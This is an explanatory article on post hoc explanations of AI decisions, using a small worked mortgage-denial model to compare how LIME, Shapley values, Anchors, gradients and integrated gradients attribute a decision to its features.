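# Post hoc explanations of individual AI decisions, from a rejected mortgage to deep neural networks

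## What a post hoc explanation is and who asks for one

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a separate procedure produces after the model has decided. The standard example is a rejected mortgage application. The lender's software estimates the applicant's risk of default, and the lender turns the application down because the estimate is too high. The applicant expected approval and asks why. The software returned only a number, so a person, or more often a second piece of software, has to work out an answer.

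Research on such answers belongs to a field called explainable AI, or XAI. Its first wave, decades ago, dealt with expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. The present wave came with machine learning, in which a program fits its own rules to past examples. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) divides the field's techniques into two groups. The first uses an "interpretable" model, one simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each decision, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules or a linear formula. The second applies a post hoc technique to a black-box model, whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose computation they cannot follow or are not allowed to see. Deep neural networks are the usual example of a black-box model.

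### Why people ask

Ben Shneiderman, who founded the University of Maryland's human-computer interaction laboratory, said on the podcast Experiencing Data that people first get a result, then ask "What happened?", and only then want to know why they didn't get parole, a mortgage or a job. In his lecture slides *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2022) uses the term "retrospective explanations", with mortgage loans as the example. He would like designers to prevent much of people's surprise at decisions by building interfaces that let them explore possible decisions in advance. In Communications of the ACM, he presents this approach as a complement to explaining rejections afterwards.

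Psychologists and philosophers studied the same situation long before there were credit models to explain. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. People ask contrastive questions about events they did not expect, wanting to know why one thing happened instead of another. A companion paper by Miller and colleagues, *Explainable AI* (2017), phrases this as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what the person expected. For the mortgage applicant, P is the denial and Q is usually approval.

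The correct answer to a "why" question depends on the foil. Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. If someone asks why it labeled a picture a spider and not a beetle, the explanation can be that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. If they ask why it didn't choose octopus, the number of legs can't be the explanation, because an octopus also has eight. The answer is that the program only classifies arthropods. Similarly, a rejected applicant might ask "Why was the answer no when I expected a yes?" or "Why did my neighbor get a loan on the same salary?" These questions call for different comparisons, and applicants rarely say which one they have in mind.

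Contrast also makes explaining easier. *Explainable AI* notes, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, that a complete answer to a contrastive question requires knowing only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event. Miller found that people expect only one or two causes, picked from a possibly endless list, and that statistics alone don't satisfy them. On this view, "Applicants like you often default" is a poor answer unless it comes with an explanation of why they do.

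In two studies by Maruf and colleagues, users of AI systems generally preferred explanations with a contrastive element, and found them especially valuable when the prediction differed from what they had expected. This preference doesn't show that the explanations were accurate.

### Model, feature, score and cutoff

In lending, a model is a function that takes facts about an applicant, called features, and returns a number, called the score. One feature might be the share of a credit limit in use. The lender denies every application whose score falls on the wrong side of a cutoff. Developers derive the function from records of past loans, adjusting it until its scores fit what borrowers did. Jung and Bracke, writing on a blog for Bank of England staff, describe a model of mortgage default that they fitted to data from 6 million UK mortgages.

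Many credit models add up their evidence in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default and 1 − p is the probability of repayment. A 50% chance of default gives 0, and a 12% chance gives about −2. The scale is convenient because separate pieces of evidence can be added together. Each extra point multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7, whatever the applicant's starting odds.

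### A small loan model

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use an example small enough to check any explanation against. An applicant has four adverse features. The comparison is with a reference, here an approved applicant who has none of them. (The literature also calls the reference the baseline.)

| Feature | Applicant | Reference | Added to the log-odds of default |
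| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short credit history (H) | yes | no | 4 if U is also present, otherwise 0 |
| High card use (U) | yes | no | 4 if H is also present, otherwise 0 (the same 4) |
| Recent delinquency (D) | yes | no | 3 |
| Many credit inquiries (Q) | yes | no | 2.5 |

With each letter equal to 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, the whole model is

score = 4·H·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q

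and the applicant scores 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5. The lender denies any application that scores above 6. The effects come from Shanklin and colleagues. Their example has no numerical cutoff, and the 6 is an addition for illustration.

The score measures how far an applicant's log-odds of default are above the reference applicant's, so a score of 0 does not mean an even chance of default. Suppose the reference applicant's true log-odds were −8, a default probability of about 0.03%. The cutoff would then be at log-odds of −2, or 12%, and the denied applicant would be at 1.5, or 82%.

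Statisticians call the term H·U an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Here, a short history and high card use count against the applicant only when they occur together. So "How much did my card use count?" has no single answer in this model. Given the short history, the card use counted for 4. Given the card use, the short history also counted for 4, yet the two together counted for only 4. Explanation methods differ in how they assign that 4 to the two features.

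Anyone can read this formula, so it needs no post hoc explanation. Because it is known, it can be used to test explanation methods. One can pretend the formula is hidden, apply a method that uses only what a real black box would reveal, and compare the resulting explanation with the formula.

### Why a network's weights are not reasons

A lender that owns a deep neural network can print out every number in it, but the numbers do not correspond to reasons. A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a fixed offset, and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The results go to the next layer. Training sets the weights and offsets.

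One such unit is enough to produce the interaction in the loan model. It adds H and U, subtracts 1, and turns any negative result into zero. It therefore outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, and the next layer multiplies that output by 4. The weight on H is 1, but the effect of H on the score is either 4 or 0, depending on U. If we double the weights in the unit, so that it computes 2H + 2U − 2, and halve the multiplier from 4 to 2, every applicant still gets the same score. A weight is therefore not a reason for a decision, since it can double without affecting any decision.

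A person can still trace how a single unit works, but a working network may have millions of weights, and its later layers respond to combinations of combinations that nobody chose or named. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told Communications of the ACM that a network trained on pictures of cats may be best described by analogy, as developing "a gut instinct". People who recognize a cat will afterwards mention the pointy ears and the tail, but in Davis's view that does not explain how they recognized it, and "generating that kind of account is a different task."

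A model can be hard to interpret even when one looks at a single feature. Jung and Bracke plotted the interest rate on a mortgage against its effect on predicted default risk. The plot was a straight line for their simple linear model, but for their machine-learning model it was a scatter of dots going up and down, with no line to describe or to extend to rates outside the data. They conclude that any explanation of how such a model works will have to be approximate.

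### Local and global, faithful and plausible

A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global explanation concerns the model's overall behavior. Jung and Bracke describe a bank customer who wants a local explanation of what about her drove her interest rate, and a manager who wants a global explanation of how the credit model works. They built their global explanation by averaging thousands of local ones. The age of the mortgage came out as the strongest driver of default risk overall, but for a particular borrower the main driver might be the high price of the house.

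Averages of this kind can mislead an individual. Suppose that few of a lender's applicants combine a short history with high card use. In the small loan model, card use would then have little effect on average, and a global ranking would put it near the bottom. But for the applicant with a score of 9.5, card use made the difference between denial and approval, because the score without it is 5.5.

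Researchers distinguish between the faithfulness and plausibility of local explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behavior on the input in question. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. If the lender told the applicant, "Your income is too low for this loan," many people would believe it, but the explanation would be entirely unfaithful because the model doesn't use income. The explanation "Your card use counted against you only because your credit history is short" sounds odd but is completely faithful.

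An applicant can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading the letter, but not its faithfulness, because that requires access to the model. The article in Communications of the ACM warns that people who generate explanations separately from the decision could choose them for intuitive appeal rather than accuracy. The harm an unfaithful explanation does depends on how it is used. Shanklin and colleagues mention a clinician who consults an explanation to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation is unfaithful, the clinician may rely on the model for the wrong reasons. Liao and Varshney add that the precision needed depends on the purpose. Approximate rules may be enough for someone who only wants to predict what a system will do next, while someone diagnosing a fault may need the causal chain.

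### Three questions an applicant may mean

Liao and Varshney list several audiences for explanations besides rejected applicants: developers who debug a model, managers who decide whether to adopt it, professionals who use its advice, and regulators who audit it. To find out what such people want to know, Liao and collaborators interviewed 20 designers about 16 machine-learning applications and collected more than 50 questions in nine categories. The categories include "Why this prediction?", "Why not a different one?", "How could the input change to get a different one?", and questions about the training data and how well the system performs.

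A mortgage applicant's single word "why" can cover at least three questions, and an answer to one of them may be useless for another.

An answer to the question "What did the model respond to?" describes what happened inside the lender's system. It is usually a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in one output. For the small loan model, giving the delinquency 3 and the inquiries 2.5 is fairly uncontroversial. The short history and the card use contribute 4 together, and their individual shares depend on how that 4 is divided.

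**What would have to change?** A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Removing the delinquency alone brings the score to 6.5, which is still a denial, even though no other feature adds as much by itself. Lowering the card use alone brings it to 5.5, which is an approval. A longer credit history would do the same, but the applicant can only wait for that, whereas they can pay down a card. In the literature, *recourse* refers only to changes that the applicant can make and that would lead to approval.

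**Was the decision right?** An applicant who asks this may suspect an error in the file, or may think that a lender shouldn't count inquiries at all or that a cutoff of 6 is too strict. A description of the model's arithmetic, however faithful, can't show that the arithmetic is fair. But an applicant has to know what to object to, and Research Features, in a summary of Shneiderman's work, says a good explanation helps people see whether to change their behavior or challenge the decision. This is also part of why US law requires creditors to state their principal reasons for a denial.

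The three questions can depend closely on each other when the file contains an error. Shanklin and colleagues consider a case where the card-use entry is wrong. With the correct entry, the applicant scores 5.5 and gets the loan. If the lender's letter lists only the delinquency and the inquiries, both of which raised the score, the applicant has no reason to check the one entry whose correction would have reversed the decision.

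## LIME and Shapley values, which score features by changing them

Someone who can't understand a model's inner workings can still change entries on an application and see how the score changes. LIME and SHAP, two very widely used feature attribution methods, both work this way. They change several features at once, collect many scores, and reduce them to one number per feature. They average the scores differently, and in the loan model the choice of average determines which features rank highest.

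### LIME fits a small model around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works on any model that answers queries. The idea is that even a very complicated model may behave roughly like a linear formula close to a single input. LIME looks for that formula and presents its coefficients as the explanation:

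1. Describe the input by simple on/off components. For a text, these can be the words it contains, and for an image, patches that one can show or gray out.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by switching random components off.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with at most K components to the weighted results, and report its coefficients.

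Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the black-box model, z is an altered copy, and z′ is the copy's on/off description. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), with D the distance between the copy and the original and σ the width of the neighborhood. The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. Here it is zero if g uses at most K components and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree model took under three seconds on a laptop. For Google's image classifier Inception it took about ten minutes.

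LIME can expose a model that is right for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of new examples correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone can see that these words have nothing to do with religion, but a loan applicant who reads "recent delinquency" in an explanation has no comparable way to notice a problem.

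To apply LIME to the loan model, we can switch each feature between the applicant's value and the reference value. Suppose that, after weighting, each feature keeps the applicant's value with probability q, independently of the others. H adds 4 only when U also keeps the applicant's value, which happens in a share q of the weighted copies, so the coefficient of H is 4q. The same argument gives U a coefficient of 4q. The effects of D and Q don't depend on other features, so their coefficients stay at 3 and 2.5.

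| Setting | Short history (H) | High card use (U) | Delinquency (D) | Inquiries (Q) | Top two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | D and Q |
| q = 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3 | 2.5 | H and U |

Both rows use the same model, applicant and reference. If LIME is limited to two features, the width of the neighborhood alone determines whether the applicant is told about the delinquency and the inquiries or about the credit history and the card.

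### How the default settings choose

In practice, q depends on a default width that few users change. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyzed the standard software for tabular data. The software gives a copy with k changed features the weight exp(−k/(2ν²)), where ν is the width. If the sampler switches each feature with probability one half, then q = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/(2ν²))). They give the default width as the square root of 0.75d, where d is the number of features, so with four features the width is 1.73 and q is about 0.54. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as 0.75 times the square root of d, which makes q about 0.56. With either default, LIME would name the delinquency and the inquiries. The history and the card use rank as the top two only if someone sets the width below about 0.67.

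With continuous features, the default neighborhood is even less local. The software divides each feature's range into four bins with equal shares of the data and picks a bin at random for every feature of every copy. If high card use fills one bin, only a quarter of the copies stay in it. The default weighting raises that share to about 28%, so the history and the card use would get about 1.1 each. The typical weighted copy then matches the applicant on only about one of the four features.

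The analysis also shows that if the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and features that the model ignores get zero, apart from sampling noise. But all applicants who fall into the same bins get the same explanation, even if their scores differ. In one experiment with a linear model, using five bins instead of four brought every coefficient close to zero, because the input was in the middle of the data. In another, on data about wines, changing the neighborhood's width flipped the sign of a coefficient, so the same feature seemed to raise the prediction at one width and lower it at another. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide neighborhoods, which avoid this erratic behavior, and consider the default width satisfactory. In the loan model, though, the wide setting hides how much card use matters for this applicant.

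Because the copies are random, two runs on the same applicant can also give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) pointed out that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty. *ABLE* (2025) lists stability and fidelity as properties that a useful local explanation should have. An explanation is stable if slight noise in the input or a new random seed changes it little. It has fidelity if the local model matches the original one close to the input.

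Recent variants mostly improve the sampling or replace the linear formula. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reports lower and steadier errors than LIME across several datasets and types of classifier. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit a decision tree built from neural network components and also report better fidelity on tabular data. A tree is promising for the loan model because it can express "card use counts only if the history is short", which a sum of four numbers can't. For linear explanations, better fitting doesn't remove the choice of width, because both rows of the table above are already the best linear fits for their value of q.

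### Shapley values average over every order

Changing each of the applicant's features alone counts the interaction's 4 twice, so the four effects add up to 13.5 although the whole score is only 9.5. The Shapley value avoids this double counting. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of it for explaining predictions and named their version SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They showed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a sum with one term per feature, and argued that the terms should be Shapley values.

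The Shapley method starts with the reference applicant and switches the features to the denied applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order of the features, then averages the changes for each feature.

Four features can be ordered in 24 ways. When the history comes before the card use, the history adds 0 and the card use adds 4. When the card use comes first, it adds 0 and the history adds 4. Each comes first in 12 of the 24 orders, so each adds 2 on average. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5 in every order. The Shapley values are therefore 2 for the history, 2 for the card use, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries, which sum to 9.5.

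The general formula groups the orders by which features came earlier:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that don't include feature i. |S| is the size of the set, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have the applicant's values. For H, only the sets containing U matter: {U}, {U, D}, {U, Q} and {U, D, Q}. Their weights are 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which add up to 1/2, so H's Shapley value is half of 4, which is again 2.

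LIME gives the same numbers at q = 0.5, but only because the interaction involves two features. If three features had to occur together, LIME at q = 0.5 would give each a quarter of the effect, and the Shapley value would give each a third.

### The axioms and what they leave open

The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only way to divide credit among features that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. Under symmetry, two features that always contribute equally get equal values, and under the dummy axiom, a feature that never contributes gets zero. Additivity means that the explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations.

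Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different list of properties. They call efficiency "local accuracy" and add "consistency", which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall. They prove that any additive method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy, consistency or both. LIME at q = 0.5 violates local accuracy because its fitted formula, including the constant term of −1, gives the applicant 8.5 instead of 9.5.

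The axioms are more debatable than they look. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a game theory textbook that describes additivity as "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, one could instead give zero to features that never matter and split the total equally among the rest, which in the loan model means 2.375 for each feature. That looks absurd for the delinquency and the inquiries, whose effects are 3 and 2.5, and Kumar and colleagues agree that additivity is necessary for simple sums. But Shapley values themselves give an equal split when a model multiplies several independent features that average zero, even if one feature has a far more extreme value than the others.

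It's also hard to say what the Shapley value of 2 for card use means to the applicant. Lowering card use on the actual application reduces the score by 4, while raising it on the reference application changes nothing. The 2 averages these cases and does not describe any single change. Kumar and colleagues point out that, in general, the effect of changing one input is only one of the contributions that go into the average. As a result, the Shapley ranking puts the delinquency first, although removing it would not reverse the denial, and card use joint last, although lowering it would.

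Kumar and colleagues also give an example with a single feature, so there is no averaging over orders. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and the average of x is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets the best possible output, 2, while the average output is 0, so the Shapley value is +2. Any change to x would lower this person's output, but the positive Shapley value might lead them to conclude that a higher x would help.

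### Computing them without trying everything

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's score for every combination of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Four features require 16 queries to the model, and twenty require more than a million. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works for every model.

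Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation is Kernel SHAP. They found that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one replaces its weights. A combination with k of the n features at the applicant's values gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of combinations of that size. With four features, combinations of one or three get 1/4, and combinations of two get 1/8. The formula gives infinite weight to k = 0 and k = 4, which forces the fit to match the reference and the applicant exactly. LIME's weights are largest close to the applicant. These weights are just as large close to the reference, so a SHAP explanation is local only in the sense that it concerns one decision.

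When there are many features, Kernel SHAP tries only a random sample of their combinations. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) notes that an accurate estimate can require running the model thousands of times for a single case, which is too many for the large image-and-text models it studies.

An older approach samples random orders, and in the loan model one can work out its sampling error by hand. In each order, H gets either 0 or 4. With an average of only 16 orders, there is a 21% chance that either the history or the card use ranks above the inquiries, reversing part of the true ranking.

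Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that almost all of Kernel SHAP's error was random variation between runs, with hardly any systematic bias. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. They also proposed to stop sampling once the largest standard deviation falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values. The original method provided no error bars and no guidance on when to stop.

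Covert and Lee's other improvement is to sample in pairs. Whenever the procedure tries one combination of features, it also tries the combination made up of the features that the first one left out. On a German credit dataset, ordinary Kernel SHAP needed 13.74 times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same accuracy. Pairing made Kernel SHAP about nine times faster on average across four datasets.

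Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, proved why pairing works. Shapley values depend only on the "odd" part of the function, which is half the difference between the score of a combination and the score of its opposite. For the interaction in the loan model, that is

½ · [4·H·U − 4·(1 − H)·(1 − U)] = 2H + 2U − 2

The product has disappeared, and the coefficients are the Shapley values, 2 and 2. Pairing removes the irrelevant part, which would otherwise only add noise. Fumagalli and colleagues used this result to build an estimator, OddSHAP, which was the most accurate in their benchmark when it could take many samples. *ShapleyOG* (2026) extends the idea to Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models. Other research avoids repeated sampling. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes FastSHAP, a method that, once trained, doesn't have to solve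 a new optimization problem for each case.

Decision trees and ensembles of trees don't require sampling. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presents an algorithm, usually called TreeSHAP, that calculates exact Shapley values in polynomial time, so the running time doesn't grow exponentially as features are added. A tree's output depends only on the features it tests on the way to a leaf, and the algorithm works along these paths instead of listing every combination of features. The values are exact only for a particular definition of v(S), and the choice of definition can change them far more than sampling error does.

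### What it means to remove a feature

Most models can't run with a feature left blank, so "removing" the card use means replacing it with something else. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen the replacement.

The simplest option is a single reference profile. So far the reference has been an applicant with no adverse features. Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with someone whose only adverse feature is a short credit history, and who also scores 0 and gets the loan. Credit history is now the same in both applications, so it gets 0 and card use gets the full 4.

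One can instead use a background sample of applicants, fill the gaps with each applicant's values in turn, and average the results. The third row below uses a sample made up of the two reference profiles in equal numbers.

| Compared with | H | U | D | Q | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An applicant with no adverse features | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| An applicant with only a short history | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
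| An equal mix of the two | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

Every row satisfies all the axioms, but card use ranks joint last in one row and first in another. The reference corresponds to the foil in Miller's account of "why" questions. With a background sample, the foil is the average score, and Kumar and colleagues object that no real case may have that score. An applicant who wonders why a neighbor with an equally short history got a loan needs the second row, but can't tell which row was used from a letter that lists only the features.

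The remaining option is to condition the fill-in values on the features that stay. To remove the card use of someone with a short history, one averages only over people who also have a short history. This keeps the combinations realistic, but it can credit features the model never uses.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with two identical features. In the loan example, suppose the file records the delinquency twice, in columns D and D′, which always agree. The model adds 3 for D and ignores D′. Half of all applicants have a delinquency, so D adds 1.5 on average, and the denied applicant's 3 is 1.5 above that.

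With an ordinary background sample, switching D′ never changes the score, so D′ gets 0 and D gets 1.5. With conditional averages, learning D′ first reveals that D must also be present, so the expected contribution rises from 1.5 to 3 and D′ is credited with the increase of 1.5. Learning D afterwards adds nothing. In the opposite order, D gets the 1.5. Averaging the two orders gives each column 0.75. If an applicant read this explanation and had the D′ entry corrected, the score would not change.

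### The dispute over conditional values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. Because these are hard to calculate, their general-purpose method treats the features as independent, which amounts to using an ordinary background sample. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is correct and the definition is wrong. In their causal argument, the question is what would happen to the output if someone changed the program's inputs, and that depends only on the program, not on what causes delinquencies in the real world. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

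Critics object that the ordinary background sample mixes features from different people and creates applicants who could not exist. Kumar and colleagues consider a model in which one feature is the product of two others. A lender's file might similarly contain income, debt and the ratio of the two. Replacing only the income leaves a ratio that no longer matches the income and debt. The model was not trained on such applications, so its output depends on how it extrapolates. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) lists the same drawback. Janzing and colleagues' argument permits these inputs because it concerns what the program would output for any input, but it gives no reason to think the outputs are very informative about real applicants.

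Kumar and colleagues don't think conditional values solve the problem. Calculating them exactly requires a separate probability distribution for every combination of features, and the values change when someone adds a redundant column. In the loan model, if adverse features are rare and independent, an unknown feature is almost certainly absent, and the conditional Shapley values of the history and the card use are about 2 each. Duplicating the card-use column raises the history's value to about 2.67 and gives the two card-use columns about 0.67 each. The history now ranks above the inquiries, although no applicant's score has changed. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are poorly suited as a general way to measure feature importance.

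In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend both versions for different purposes. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the lender's model, so the explanation should be "true to the model" and give no credit to features the model doesn't use. A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug cares about the disease rather than any one model, so the explanation should be "true to the data" and spread credit over correlated genes.

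They tested the loan case on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a simple linear model of default, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of the top features with their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the ordinary ranking than with the conditional one. In a linear model, however, a feature's ordinary Shapley value is its coefficient times the applicant's distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when the feature is replaced with its average. The test therefore favors the ordinary version almost by construction, and the result is weaker evidence than it seems. Applicants also cannot change some of the features, such as age.

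The biology test used real gene data with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ordinary ones when the model used only a few genes from each correlated group. But ordinary Shapley values worked about as well with a different kind of linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. That approach took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

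Conditional values may still be useful to someone auditing a lender. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, but the index still received credit because it correlated with features the model did use. An auditor could look for the same pattern with a protected characteristic that the lender had left out of its model. Chen and colleagues note that simpler checks of correlation can also find features that stand in for an omitted one.

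*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of whether to condition on the other features as a source of controversy. If the applicant wants to know what the model responded to, Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument, which is against conditioning, because the duplicate delinquency column played no part in the denial. That settles whether to condition, but not which applicants to compare with.

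### Anchors gives a rule instead of scores

LIME's creators later proposed Anchors, which also queries the model with altered copies of the input but returns a short if-then rule. According to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), Anchors uses a bandit search to look for a few conditions that almost guarantee the model's decision, whatever the other features are. The search spends more queries on the candidate rules that look promising.

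For the denied applicant, one such rule is "deny if the history is short, card use is high and there is a recent delinquency". Those three features give a score of at least 7, with or without the inquiries. Another is "deny if the history is short, card use is high and there are many inquiries", which gives a score of at least 6.5. Because both rules are always right and equally short, a random search could return either one. This fits the marks Sovrano and colleagues gave Anchors, which were the highest, 5, for brevity and the lowest, 1, for stability. They based these marks on their reading of the literature, not on new measurements.

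Any rule that always holds for this applicant must include both the short history and the high card use. If either is absent, the score is at most 5.5 and the lender approves the loan. Shapley values rank these two features last when the applicant is compared with one who has no adverse features.

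## Gradient methods, which use the network's own derivatives

LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs, but they may have to query the model thousands of times to explain one decision. A lender that owns a neural network can use less computation by calculating the gradient of the score. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature, giving the rate at which the score would change if that feature changed slightly and the others stayed the same.

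Backpropagation, which developers use to compute slopes when training a network, can also compute the slopes for its inputs. The lender first runs the applicant through the network and stores what each unit receives. The procedure then works backward from the score, multiplying by each weight and by the slope of each unit's simple function, and adding the results where several routes lead to the same input. This takes about one extra pass through the network, whether it has four inputs or a hundred thousand. Changing the inputs one at a time would take a separate run for each.

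For the denied applicant, the unit behind the loan model's interaction receives H + U − 1 = 1, which is positive, so the unit's slope is 1. With the multiplier of 4 and the weight of 1 on H, the slope of the score with respect to H is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. If the unit's weights are doubled and the multiplier is halved, the slope is still 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The gradient therefore avoids one problem with reading weights as reasons, because it depends on what the network computes and not on how its weights are scaled.

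Gradients are much less useful for decision trees. A tree's output stays flat and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

### Plain gradients and saliency maps

Gradients can be applied to the loan model if each feature can take any value from 0 to 1 and the score is still 4HU + 3D + 2.5Q. The slope for H is 4U, the slope for U is 4H, and the slopes for D and Q are always 3 and 2.5. The denied applicant has a 1 for every feature, so the gradient is 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. These add up to 13.5, although the score is 9.5, because the gradient counts the interaction between H and U twice, as changing each feature alone also does.

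The gradient's numbers are not shares of the score, but each one still correctly describes what would happen if only that feature changed. Two features could each reverse the denial alone, and the gradient ranks them first, while Shapley values computed against the same reference rank them last.

For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and the result is a picture called a saliency map. Bright areas mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the score for a class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced these maps for deep image classifiers and used them as a starting point for outlining objects in photographs.

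Plain gradients fail when a feature has already had its full effect, a problem known as saturation. Suppose a model adds 1 point to an applicant's score for a first late payment and nothing for later ones. For an applicant with two late payments, the gradient of the score is zero because a slightly higher or lower number would not change it, even though late payments added a point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same function to show that gradients can miss a feature that changed the output.

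The other common problem is noise. In deep networks, slopes can vary erratically between nearly identical inputs, and saliency maps often look speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients, which makes the maps cleaner but requires a backward pass for every copy.

A simple variant multiplies each slope by the value of the input. For someone with a short history and no card use, the slope for card use is 4. That is a useful warning, but card use has added nothing to this person's score, so the variant correctly gives it 0. For the denied applicant, every input is 1, so the numbers stay the same. The variant fails when an input's value of zero matters to the decision. If the file recorded credit history in years, an applicant with zero years would get 0 for it, even if that was the main reason for the denial.

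### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method starts at a reference input, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and averages the slopes along the way. It then multiplies each average by how far that feature moved:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα

Here x is the applicant, x′ is the reference, f is the model, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. In the late-payment example, the slope is 1 between zero and one late payment and 0 between one and two. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the two-payment difference gives the correct effect, 1.

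In the loan model with a reference of all zeros, every feature equals α at each point on the line. The slopes for H and U are therefore both 4α, which grows from 0 to 4 and averages 2. The slopes for D and Q don't change, so integrated gradients gives 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 for H, U, D and Q, which add up to 9.5. The plain gradient takes the slope for card use only at the end of the line, where the short history is fully present, while integrated gradients also counts the earlier points, where the history is only partly present and card use matters less.

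The numbers always add up to the difference between the two scores, because the slopes along the line account for the entire rise. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and cite insurance premiums based on credit features as a case where it matters. Software approximates the result by adding up slopes at a limited number of points. The researchers found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. With 20 evenly spaced steps ending at the applicant, the history and the card use would get 2.1 each, and the total would be 9.7. Comparing this total with the true difference of 9.5 is an easy way to check whether there were enough steps.

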